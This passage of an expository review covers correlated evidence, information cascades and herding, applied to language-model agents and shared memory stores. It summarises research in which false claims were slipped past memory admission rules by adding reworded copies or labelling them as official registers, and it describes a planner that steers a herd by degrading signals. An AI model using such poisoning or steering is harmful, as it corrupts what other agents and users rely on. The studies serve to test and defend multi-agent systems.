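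The first few signals settle at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the total weight, so the effective sample size is 3 however long the line. The total weight doubles with each agent, which makes late agents almost certain. Unlike in an information cascade, every agent's belief still includes its own signal, but a late agent's signal makes hardly any difference.

To vary how much agents see, Dasaratha and He give every link a weight q, which is roughly the chance of seeing a given predecessor. The signals are normally distributed around 1 or −1, depending on the truth, with standard deviation σ. The probability that the society becomes certain of the wrong answer is then

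Φ(−(1/σ)√((q + 2)/q))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The quantity (q + 2)/q is the effective sample size of the late agents. With σ = 2, a single signal is right 69% of the time, and the formula gives:

| Link weight q | Effective sample size | Chance of certainty in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 | 6.7% |
| 0.75 | 3.7 | 16.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 19.3% |

When each agent observes few others, the group combines more private signals before an early opinion dominates. In DeGroot's model, by contrast, Dasaratha and He point out that density has no effect on what a large network learns. So adding links is a doubtful remedy for concentrated influence if agents act in sequence and ignore the overlap among their sources.

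Dasaratha and He (2019) tested this on 1,040 online workers in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*. Groups of 40 took turns guessing which of two states was true, using a private signal and some of the earlier guesses. In 130 sparse networks, each person had a 25% chance of seeing any given earlier guess, and in 130 dense ones a 75% chance. People using only their private signals would have been right 69.15% of the time. The last eight people in each group beat this by 8.73 percentage points in the sparse networks and by 4.12 points in the dense ones (p = 0.0239).

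Rational agents would have done far better. Dasaratha and He calculate that the 33rd would be right at least 96.8% of the time in a dense network. They also ran a version in which the first 32 people saw only their own signals, making their guesses independent. Seeing more of these guesses raised the accuracy of the last eight people from 68.2% to 72.5%. This is good evidence that overlap causes the harm, but correlation neglect was evidently not their only mistake, since 68.2% is slightly below what they could have achieved by ignoring everyone else. When early movers could also see others' guesses, they benefited from seeing more, so density made no significant difference to accuracy averaged over all 40 positions.

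### How one false record gathers support

A shared memory store can produce the same doubling without any new signals. Suppose a billing agent records that refunds to a certain bank always arrive within a day. It gives the claim confidence 0.65 because such records are right 65% of the time, but this one is false. A second agent, with no evidence of its own, reads the record and stores the claim again in different words, also with confidence 0.65. A third agent finds two entries, treats them as independent and stores the claim at 0.78. The fourth finds three entries and stores it at 0.92, and the fifth stores it at 0.993. Although no agent has lied, the store now contains five entries that rest on a single piece of evidence.

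In a write-back loop, agents read a record, restate it and write it back, and later readers mistake the restatements for independent support. To avoid this mistake, a later reader would need to know that the entries came from the same record. Comparing the texts might not reveal this, because the wording has changed.

### Whether language models discount copies

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how common copies are in the news. In a sample of 200,000 English articles, software linked 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of these copies arose through news agencies, common ownership or syndication. The 18.9% is a lower bound, because many of the articles' matching copies were not in the sample.

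They then asked four language models to judge claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the reports. The table shows how often each model accepted a false claim.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports worded differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% | 34% |
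| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% | 100% |

For the two small models, three copies were far more persuasive than one report, and the note about the copies' origin made no significant difference. But these models accepted fewer lies with ten copies than with three, so they weren't simply counting. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the lies.

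Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note but didn't treat the copies as one report, since it accepted 64% of the lies with one report and none with three copies and the note. In every condition, the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so a note that makes a model reject lies in this way also makes it reject true claims. All four models are weak by the standards of late 2026.

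Stronger language models can calculate how much weight correlated reports deserve when they get all the numbers. Shao and colleagues generated 2,976 small problems with two sources and three reports from each, and told the models how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from one source were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability on all but one or two problems. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports from one source too much weight at every level of correlation. When the reports were exact copies, it counted three of them as about 2.9 independent reports.

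Outside such problems, nobody states the correlation. In another test, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words and withheld some of the other numbers. In 319 of 998 problems, Opus came within 0.001 of the answer implied by the full information, and Sol did so in 435.

A model can also recognise that two papers share a source and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with published medical trials. In one set of papers, the models started with the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, and then received either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE. When asked which of the two came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten attempts. But when it had to combine the evidence in a separate conversation, it marked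 the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

GPT-5.5 did the same with two other drug treatments. Three cases are few, and repeating a question mainly shows that the answer is stable. Still, the result suggests that asking a model whether two reports share a source is a poor test of how it will weigh them.

### Why an instruction to count once can help or hurt

A simple remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. In two further medical cases, Krishna and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to combine the evidence by trial, and the error rate fell from four in five attempts to zero. The model still gave weight to the independent trial.

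Shao and colleagues found that a stricter instruction, to use only the earliest report from each source and ignore the rest, can make models' estimates worse. The rule is exactly right if the later reports are copies, but it discards evidence if they are not. A model that follows it perfectly replaces its own error with the rule's error, so it improves only if its own error was larger. The Haiku results show the point at which this happens. Errors are average squared distances from the exact probability.

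| Correlation between reports from one source | Error of the rule itself | Haiku without the instruction | Haiku with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Haiku followed the instruction almost perfectly, so its error with the instruction matched the rule's closely. The instruction began to help at a correlation somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. Opus and Sol had almost no error without the instruction, so it could only increase their error. When the reports were independent, following it raised their error to 0.044.

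GPT-6 Luna made a different mistake. It tended to repeat the starting probability given in the problem and give the reports too little weight. When the reports were independent, the instruction lowered Luna's error from 0.079 to 0.065, but its answers matched the rule in only 165 of 744 problems. In nearly all of those 165, the rule's answer was the starting probability. The instruction probably helped because it led Luna to give the reports some weight. At higher correlations, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

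Whether a model obeys is therefore a bad guide to whether the instruction helps. A milder note explained that a copy adds nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that the model should avoid both over-counting and under-counting. This note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku much less than the strict rule did when the reports were copies.

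One can also remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed the model only one report from each chain of copies. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell to 9%, from between 57% and 67%, while the share of truths it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. However, software that compares texts caught none of the copies that three language models had rewritten. Metales and colleagues caught most of those with a second test, which checks whether a report names any people, places or organisations that the earlier one did not, but this test recognised only 17% of the naturally occurring articles that derived from the same source.

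### Deciding what enters shared memory

A memory store needs a rule for what to let in, because later readers may have nothing else to rely on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such rules in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, using what they call the Correlated Promotion Benchmark. One half scores decisions against the rule that a claim needs two independent sources, using 400 fixed test cases built mainly from public fact-checking data. The other half runs a live team.

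Each live run has six agents, six rounds and a fictional scenario. The agents read their assigned sources and the shared store, then propose claims. The options under an admission policy are to admit a claim, request more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. Only admitted claims enter the store. At the end, a separate agent answers a question using only the store. The researchers fixed in advance which sources were copies of which, and logged everything the agents read and wrote.

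They ran 100 scenarios with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The table gives the range across the four. The last column counts only scenarios that contained a true answer.

| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Final answer is false | Final answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Vote: some cited source supports the claim and nothing visible contradicts it | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
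| A language model judges | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Three rules that merge or discount suspected copies | 12–33% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 13–17% |
| Source type: recent support from an authoritative kind of document, with no contradiction | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

An eighth policy kept everything private, so the final agent never had anything to go on.

The rules aimed at copies blocked many falsehoods but an even larger share of the truths, and the final agent could seldom answer correctly. Only the source-type rule kept false answers rare while letting the final agent answer most questions. False answers made up 6–9% under this rule, against 22–47% under the other policies that still allowed answers. (With Claude Opus 5 as judge, the share was 19%, but the final agent gave only 40% of the possible true answers.) The source-type rule also blocked more than half of the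 true claims. This prevented fewer correct answers than one might expect, probably because many of those claims repeated something already in the store. However, the rule never led to a correct answer in scenarios that required the agents to combine background knowledge with a later report.

Once a falsehood was in the store with nothing to contradict it, the final agent repeated it 97–99% of the time, whichever model it ran on. The agent had no other source, so this measures how much its answer depends on which claims enter the store, not how gullible the models would be if they could check. When the store held one true claim and one false claim, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases and both answers in another 46. With three or more false claims against one true one, it gave only the false answer in 42% of 24 cases. All the contested cases came from one type of scenario.

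Li and colleagues then tried to get false claims past the rules by giving one agent a false source and a second source that copied it. The vote that requires two independent sources blocked every word-for-word copy, but when the copy was reworded, the final agent gave the false answer 68% of the time. The source-type rule blocked both kinds of copy when they were labeled as ordinary web text. When the reworded copy was labeled as an official register, false answers rose to 70%.

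Knowing exactly who copied whom solves only part of the problem, because independent sources can both be wrong. When Li and colleagues gave the two-source vote the true list of copies, it blocked every copied claim, true or false. But it still accepted 95% of the false claims whose second source was not a copy.

Two published memory tools did little better than admitting every claim. Mem0 merges duplicates, and its merges mostly combined false claims with false entries already in the store. A-MemGuard checks whether a claim is consistent with its cited sources and with nearby records. It rejected at most 18% of false claims, because most of them matched the sources they cited.

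Li and colleagues also used the benchmark to test the write-back loop directly, by admitting every claim but stopping the agents from reading the store. The Claude Opus 5 agents then proposed 2.2 claims per run, down from 8.3, so most of their earlier proposals had come after reading shared memory. The loop added agreement, but the number of false entries hardly changed, at 28 with reading and 27 without.

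This is some evidence against the idea that repeated counting decides the outcome in shared memory today. If a reader believes a single unchallenged record almost every time, extra copies can do little to increase that belief. They could matter more when a true record contradicts the false one, or when a policy admits claims based on their apparent support. Li and colleagues did not test whether the loop leads such policies to admit more falsehoods.

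### Provenance for a norm

The claims in these experiments are factual, so their provenance, the record of where they came from, can end at something that somebody observed or measured. "Confirm first, look it up later" is a norm, so it can't be traced to an observation. A useful record of its origin would have to include who adopted it and what authority they had to do so. If the company's written policy contains the norm, one entry is enough. If an agent made it up, fifty restatements by other agents add no authority, so they should probably not count at all, even though a copied fact should count once.

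Any facts offered in support of the norm can be traced to their sources in the usual way. An auditor could trace the billing agent's claim that customers give top ratings for quick confirmations to actual ratings, and might discover that five notes all rest on one customer. Reports of what people want work similarly, because the people are the sources. Each customer who asks for quick confirmation is one piece of evidence about customers' preferences, however many notes describe the request. The record should also keep the norm's scope, because an agent restating a rule that a manager approved for small refunds can easily drop that restriction.

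Of the policies Li and colleagues tested, the source-type rule comes closest to checking authority, but it failed when a copy carried a false label. A store of norms would therefore need labels that the agents cannot write themselves. Anthropic's memory product logs the author of each entry, which identifies the agent that wrote a note but not where that agent got the idea. To trace ideas to their sources, the benchmark relied on agents to declare which shared records they had used, and the Qwen agents never declared any.

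## The view that the order of observation decides the outcome

Two papers published in 1992 showed that even perfectly rational agents, who would never count one source twice, can almost all choose wrongly if they choose one after another and each sees what the earlier ones did but not why. In these models, the outcome depends heavily on whose evidence happens to come first.

### How a cascade starts

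*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a line of agents who each decide once whether to adopt or reject something. Suppose it is a new accounting tool that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent tries it briefly and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Each agent also sees all the earlier decisions and wants to adopt the tool only if it is good. An agent who finds both options equally attractive tosses a coin.

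1. The first agent has only its own signal, so it follows it. Everyone else can infer the signal from the decision.
2. Suppose the first agent adopts. If the second agent's signal is favourable, it adopts too. If the signal is unfavourable, the two signals cancel, and it tosses the coin.
3. Suppose both have adopted. Two adoptions in a row have a probability of 59.5% if the tool is good (0.7 × 0.85) and 19.5% if it is bad (0.3 × 0.65), so the third agent starts with odds of about 3.05 to 1 in the tool's favour. An unfavourable signal of its own only lowers the odds to 1.3 to 1. It adopts whatever its signal says.
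4. The third agent's decision therefore tells the fourth nothing. The fourth agent is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after it.

An information cascade begins as soon as one choice leads by two. If the first two agents choose differently, which happens 21% of the time, their signals must have been opposite, and the third agent is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten decisions is therefore 0.21⁵, or 0.04%.

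If the tool is good, each pair of agents starts a correct cascade with probability 59.5% and a wrong one with probability 19.5%. The chance of ending up in the wrong one is therefore 19.5/79, or 24.7%. With p for the accuracy of a signal, the general formula in the 1992 paper is

(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

The number of agents does not appear in it, because late agents add nothing.

| Accuracy of each signal | Chance of a wrong cascade | Late agents who choose correctly | Majority vote of three independent agents |
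|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 43.4% | 56.6% | 57.5% |
| 60% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 64.8% |
| 70% | 24.7% | 75.3% | 78.4% |
| 80% | 14.3% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 6.0% | 94.0% | 97.2% |

In every row, the millionth agent in the queue does worse than three agents who vote without consulting one another. It is still right to copy, because copying gives the correct answer 75.3% of the time and its own signal only 70%. It also knows there is a one-in-four chance that everyone is wrong, whereas naive agents over-count and end up almost certain.

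The same signals can lead to opposite results depending on their order. If the first four signals are two favourable ones followed by two unfavourable ones, everyone adopts, but everyone rejects if the unfavourable ones come first.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a starker example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, A and B, and there is a 51% chance that A is better. Ninety-nine of them have signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so the second person chooses A because of its slight initial advantage. Everyone else chooses A for the same reason, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed their own signal, everyone after them would have chosen B. Banerjee calls this harm to later people the herd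 externality.

Cascades like these depend on actions being coarse. A decision to adopt looks the same whether the agent was 51% or 99% sure. If agents could see earlier agents' signals, the group would eventually learn the truth. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that a continuous range of actions usually prevents cascades too, because each agent's choice shifts slightly with its signal. Banerjee's formal model has a continuous range of options but still produces cascades, because only the exactly right option yields any reward, so an agent gains nothing by moving slightly away from a predecessor's choice. Language-model agents that explain their evidence to each other are therefore less prone to cascades than agents that see only votes, ratings or download counts.

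### When better information makes the group worse

If the first agent's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second agent defers to the first even when its own signal disagrees, and a cascade starts at once. Late agents are then right 71% of the time instead of 75.3%. If the first agent were slightly less accurate than the others, the second would rely on its own signal, which would give later agents more to learn from. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite voting in reverse order of seniority as a way to limit the influence of senior judges. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted this way, and some courts still do, including those of the US Navy.

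Overconfidence can help for a related reason. Suppose the second agent wrongly thinks its signal is slightly better than the first agent's, and the others know about this mistake. When its signal conflicts with the first agent's decision, it follows its signal instead of tossing a coin, so its decision always reveals its signal. If signals are correct 70% of the time, this one overconfident agent raises the accuracy of late agents from 75.3% to 80.6%.

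Someone who controls the agents' information can exploit these effects without lying. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner that chooses how accurate each agent's signal is and may want the agents to choose a particular option whether or not it is right. Suppose everyone can infer from earlier choices that this option has a 60% chance of being right. Agents whose signals are 70% accurate will still reject it if their signal is unfavourable. If the planner makes the signals only 55% accurate, all the agents will choose it whatever their signals indicate. At some levels of public belief, a planner that favours one option does best by making signals vague, even though the agents know how accurate the signals are. In simulations, a language model playing the planner behaved broadly as the theory predicts, with some notable deviations.

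### Why cascades break easily

A cascade does not get harder to break as more people join, unlike a herd held together by punishment or a wish to conform. In the accounting example, the odds in the tool's favour stay at 3.05 to 1 whether three agents have adopted it or three million. If someone then publishes an unfavourable report of a kind that is right just 57% of the time, the odds fall to 2.3 to 1, low enough for an unfavourable private signal to outweigh them. The next agent therefore follows its own signal, and its decision gives the others new information, though the herd may still recover.

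In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional releases of public information help when private signals are 75% accurate. With no releases, the thousandth agent is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one release per thousand agents and to 98% with an average of ten, even though each release is no more informative than a single private signal.

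A weak public report can do harm if it appears before anyone has acted. If it is slightly more accurate than the private signals, everyone follows it, and their actions reveal none of their own evidence. Once a cascade has started, actions no longer reveal private evidence, so a public report can only help.

### Signals that can outweigh any herd

Asymptotic learning means that the probability of a correct choice approaches one for agents later and later in the sequence. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that when everyone sees all earlier actions, the whole line can settle on the wrong action if and only if private signals have bounded strength. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how strongly one can favour an answer. For example, a signal that is right 70% of the time is bounded because it can never shift the odds by more than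 a factor of 7/3.

Measurements with normally distributed errors are unbounded, meaning that a sufficiently extreme reading can outweigh any history. Suppose the readings average 1 if the tool is good and −1 if it is bad, with a standard deviation of 2, and earlier decisions imply odds of 20 to 1 that the tool is good. An agent will then reject the tool only if its reading is below about −6. About one agent in 160 will get such a reading if the tool is bad, and about one in 4,200 if it is good. A rejection is therefore strong evidence that the herd is wrong, and a wrong herd will eventually produce one.

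However, Smith and Sørensen's draft shows that even when a correct herd is inevitable, the average time before it starts is infinite unless some signals reveal the truth outright. A guarantee that the group will eventually be right is therefore much weaker than it sounds. An agent that can look up a refund in the bank's own records is better placed than any of these agents because its signal is close to conclusive.

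Smith and Sørensen also found that a background rate of random mistakes does not affect what agents learn in the long run. Differing preferences can do more harm. If some agents prefer one action in a given state of the world and others prefer the opposite, later agents may be unable to tell whether a choice reflected evidence or preference. Learning can then stop with agents of each type permanently split between the two actions, which Smith and Sørensen call confounded learning.

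### Who needs to see whom

Agents rarely see everyone who acted before them. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011) let each agent see a random group of predecessors. Their central condition, expanding observations, requires that for any fixed number K, the chance that agent n sees nobody after agent K shrinks to zero as n grows. This rules out networks in which agents keep relying on the same few early actions. The condition holds if each agent sees only its immediate predecessor, but not if everyone sees only the first ten agents.

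In the 2008 working paper of the same title, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that asymptotic learning requires expanding observations, and that expanding observations are sufficient when private signals are unbounded. A chain in which each agent sees only its predecessor illustrates the main idea. An agent could copy its predecessor and be right equally often, but it does better because its own signal is sometimes strong enough to justify overruling the predecessor. These improvements accumulate along the chain, and the probability of being right approaches one.

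A network can pass this test even if a few agents receive a great deal of attention. Suppose everyone sees agent 1 and one randomly chosen predecessor. Under DeGroot's repeated averaging, an agent this prominent can keep a large society from the truth. Rational agents, however, know that agent 1 is over-represented and adjust for it, so they still learn the truth if signals are unbounded. It is unclear how far this result applies in practice, because the adjustment requires each agent to know how the whole network was formed.

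With bounded signals, agents in most common networks do not learn the truth asymptotically. Learning fails if they see everyone before them, if they see at most one predecessor, or if they each sample the same fixed number of predecessors at random. Acemoglu and colleagues found an exception in which each agent usually sees all earlier actions but occasionally sees none. If the chance of seeing none falls towards zero slowly enough that such agents keep appearing, the group learns the truth even from weak signals.

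For example, suppose agent n sees nobody with probability 1/√n. About 20 of the first 115 agents then act alone, following only their own signals. Later agents don't know who acted alone, but they can recognise dissent. If each signal is correct 70% of the time, about 6 of those 20 agents will go against a correct herd, and about 14 will go against a wrong one. As more agents act alone, the two cases become easier to tell apart. The share of agents acting alone keeps falling, so almost everyone benefits from the few who couldn't copy.

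Banerjee suggests a simpler arrangement, in which the first few people decide without seeing one another's choices. If the first eleven agents with 70% signals do this, their majority is right 92% of the time, and everyone from the twelfth agent on can be at least that accurate. However, the later members of the first eleven are right 70% of the time, instead of about 75% if they could see earlier choices. A developer can do the same with language models by collecting all their answers before showing any model the others' answers, although this doesn't remove errors the models share.

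### The Music Lab with language models

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how early choices affect people with an experiment called the Music Lab. They gave participants the same 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets. In some markets participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, and in one they couldn't. When the counts were visible, popular songs became more popular, and the most downloaded song differed between markets.

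In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with 168,480 language-model agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They created 17 worlds for each of 13 models. One was an independent world, where 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts. In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order. In eight strong-influence worlds, they saw the counts with the titles ordered by popularity. The 48 songs were newly generated, and the agents, who had different personas and musical tastes, read the lyrics instead of listening. Each agent chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four songs to recommend. In the influence worlds, the next agent then saw the updated counts.

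Hashemi and colleagues measured a song's intrinsic appeal by its share of recommendations in the independent world. They measured herding by comparing these shares (q) with the shares in each influenced world (p), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two match. Averaged over the models, the divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The gap was smaller under strong influence mainly because people herded much more when the list was ordered by popularity.

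Under strong influence, the recommendations of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its intrinsic appeal did in all 13 models. The same was true among people under strong influence, but not under weak influence.

The human herds also tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, popularity matched intrinsic appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Under weak influence, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Some of the language-model worlds moved closer to intrinsic appeal and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The language-model herds might have corrected themselves in a longer experiment.

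More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much as people did. Under weak influence, the correlation was −0.55, just short of statistical significance. None of the strongest models of late 2026 were tested, and the trend suggests that they would herd less on this task. But even the less susceptible models did not reliably correct themselves.

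The comparison with people is only rough, because the human participants heard real songs, could sample as many as they liked and downloaded them instead of recommending them. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched human experiment is needed. When they let the agents choose 12 titles instead of four, herding decreased but the main patterns remained. The agents often followed the crowd, but their behaviour was not a cascade in the strict sense defined in 1992, since there is no evidence that any agent ignored the lyrics altogether. The songs had no correct ranking, so the experiment measures how far early choices moved a group from its members' independent judgement, not how often they led it to a false belief.

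### Predicting a cascade from one agent

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) show that a developer can sometimes predict from a single agent's answers, before deployment, whether a group will herd. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running on the small model Mistral 7B, in which agents decided whether to share a political post that a few others had shared at the start. Each time another of an agent's contacts shared the post, the software gave the agent the number of contacts who had done so and asked it to decide, so an agent that declined could be asked again several times. An agent with a 10% chance of sharing at each request has a 41% chance of sharing by the fifth.

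Baumann and Starnini then asked the model the same question outside the network, 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers. The answer depended on more than the fraction of contacts who had shared. With 2 sharers among 10 contacts, the model shared a post at most 1% of the time. With 20 among 100, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

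These measurements let them predict how far a post would spread in the full simulations and how many initial sharers it needed to take off. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts failed, especially in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others. Sharing also depended on the post. When one of three contacts had shared a post, the model shared the gun rights post 82% of the time, but each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. On a sparse network, where most agents have few contacts, the gun rights post was the only one whose reach jumped suddenly, from about 1.6% of agents at the start to 73%.

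The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the separate questions were identical to the ones in the simulation. This makes the success of the predictions less surprising. Predicting agents that remember earlier conversations or read each other's arguments would require many more measurements. The network's structure alone is still not enough to predict a cascade, because in the study one post spread and another stopped on the same network.

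### Whether the test format creates the herding

The prompts in both experiments state explicitly what others have done. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026; first released in 2025), an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers, argues that this kind of prompt can produce herding by itself. When six recent models read the instructions used in these simulations, they correctly identified the experiment in about 65% of cases. A model that recognises a famous experiment may act out the expected result.

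The audit includes a new version of a 2025 herding study in which a model answered a question, read a line such as "10 others chose A" and could then change its answer. In the new version, the model had to infer the others' opinions from a round-table discussion. The odds that it changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original format, and the herding disappeared in some configurations of the new one. This is good evidence that the format matters, but weaker evidence that the original herding was an artefact, because a discussion also makes it harder to tell what the majority thinks, and even a rational agent would follow an unclear majority less.

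The audit covers papers up to May 2026, so it includes neither of the experiments above. Its objection applies more strongly to the sharing study, where each decision was a reply to a single prompt that included a count. The prompt also told the agent to maximise engagement, which probably encouraged sharing. The measured percentages may therefore be a poor guide to how agents behave when they come across posts by reading a feed.

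The Music Lab replication is less vulnerable to this objection because its counts came from earlier agents' choices rather than being invented by the researchers. The agents might still have recognised the well-known design. But agents that choose among products, songs or software packages online often do see a count next to each option, so a tendency to follow the count is a real risk there, even if it would vanish in conversation. The objection doesn't affect the 1992 models, which are proofs about rational agents, or the original Music Lab, whose participants were people.

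## The view that fast agreement ends the search too early

In the models discussed so far, agents receive evidence from outside and only have to pool it. But many groups have to produce their own evidence. Doctors find out how well a drug works by prescribing it, and farmers find out what a seed yields by planting it. When everyone in such a group settles on one option, nobody tries the others, so the group stops learning about them. Early agreement can then preserve a mistake that a few more trials would have exposed.

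### Two drugs and a network of doctors

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the standard model of this problem in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later used it to simulate communities of scientists. It is a two-armed bandit, a term that comes from slot machines: a gambler faces two machines and learns about each one only by playing it. The version that Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, simulated works like this in medical terms:

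1. Drug A is old, and everyone knows that it cures 50% of patients. Drug B is new. It cures either 50.1% or 49.9%, and the doctors don't know which. In fact it cures 50.1%.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is the better drug.
3. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that currently seems better.
4. Each doctor sees the results of that batch and of the neighbours' batches, and updates by Bayes' rule. Results for A carry no news about B.
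5. The run ends when all the doctors prescribe A, because no more evidence about B can then arrive, or when all of them are more than 99.99% sure of B.

These doctors share their full results, not just their choices, and count each result once, so neither information cascades nor repeated counting contributes to their error.

Zollman illustrates the danger with four researchers who assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to a new treatment being better, so only the last two test it. Suppose the treatment is in fact better, but both get results that are 1.5 times as likely if it is worse, which happens 16% of the time. If all four hear both results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody tests the treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56, and she would have run another experiment.

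The group can only go wrong in this direction. If the new drug is worse, whoever keeps prescribing it will eventually notice.

### Why full sharing makes a group give up sooner

The difference between the drugs is so small that a batch of 1,000 patients makes the worse drug look better 46% of the time. Each batch barely moves a doctor's belief, but a run of misleading batches can push it below one half, and the doctor then gives up on B. If B is better, the chance that the evidence ever shrinks the odds in B's favour by a factor of k is at most 1/k, and with steps this small it is close to 1/k. A doctor working alone who starts 90% sure that B is better has odds of 9 to 1, and so gives up on B with a probability of about 1/9. For one who starts 60% sure, the probability is about 2/3.

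In a complete graph, where everyone sees everyone's results, all the doctors' odds move by the same factor. The last to give up is the one who started out most optimistic, and the testing ends there. The whole group is therefore about as persistent as its most optimistic member would be alone. Averaging over the random starting beliefs gives the chance that n doctors abandon the better drug:

(1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ) / (n − 1)

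This is about 29% for four doctors, 19% for six, 11% for ten and 1% for a hundred. Extra doctors help mainly because a larger group is more likely to include someone very hard to discourage.

In a cycle, each doctor sees only the results of the two doctors next to them. Unlucky results in one part of the cycle take many rounds to affect the rest. The group stops testing only if every part stops, and doctors who continue can persuade the others to resume.

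Zollman ran 10,000 simulations of each network and published the comparison as graphs. At every size he tried, the cycle settled on the better drug most often and the complete graph least often. When Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulation, they gave exact figures for 100 doctors:

| Network | Runs that end with the better drug | Average rounds until agreement |
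|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 99.12% | 20 |
| Cycle | 100% | 1,977 |

The formula gives 99.0% for the complete graph, which is close. A rough calculation also accounts for the times. A doctor who starts at even odds needs, on average, about 1,150 batches of results for B to become 99.99% sure. A hundred doctors who share everything could collect those in 12 rounds if they all prescribed B from the start. A doctor on the cycle sees at most three batches per round and so needs more than 380 rounds, and the doctors around the circle first have to switch to B one after another.

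### Whether a central agent is to blame

Bala and Goyal had found what looked like a case of concentrated influence. In an infinite line of agents who each see only their immediate neighbours, the group always settles on the better option. When the network also includes a "royal family", a few agents whom everybody can see, the group may settle on the worse option, because bad luck among those few discourages the whole population at once.

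Zollman's simulations suggest a different cause of failure, the network's density (the share of possible links that exist). The wheel, a cycle with one agent that is linked to everybody, did worse than the plain cycle but better than the complete graph, in which no agent has more links than another. He also simulated every possible network of three to six agents. Among those with six, success rates ranged from about 80% to about 90%, and the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Density predicted failure better than any other common measure, and inequality in the number of links did not correlate with success.

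This view conflicts with the averaging model, in which the complete graph does as well as any network can because it gives everyone equal influence. In the bandit model, equal influence does not protect a group whose members all become discouraged together. Zollman found that after disappointing results for the new option, about four times as many agents switched in a complete group of six as in the most reliable group of six.

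### How often sparse links help

Zollman had thought that changing the numbers would not change the ranking of the networks. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this with at least 10,000 runs per setting and found that the cycle's advantage often disappears. With ten doctors and batches of 1,000, the advantage was under two percentage points when drug B cured 51% of patients, and zero when it cured 52.5% or more. A batch is misleading 25% of the time in the first case and only 5% in the second, so a sparse network has few misleading results to keep from spreading. Larger batches and larger groups also shrank the advantage. The cycle never did worse than the complete graph, but it was always slower.

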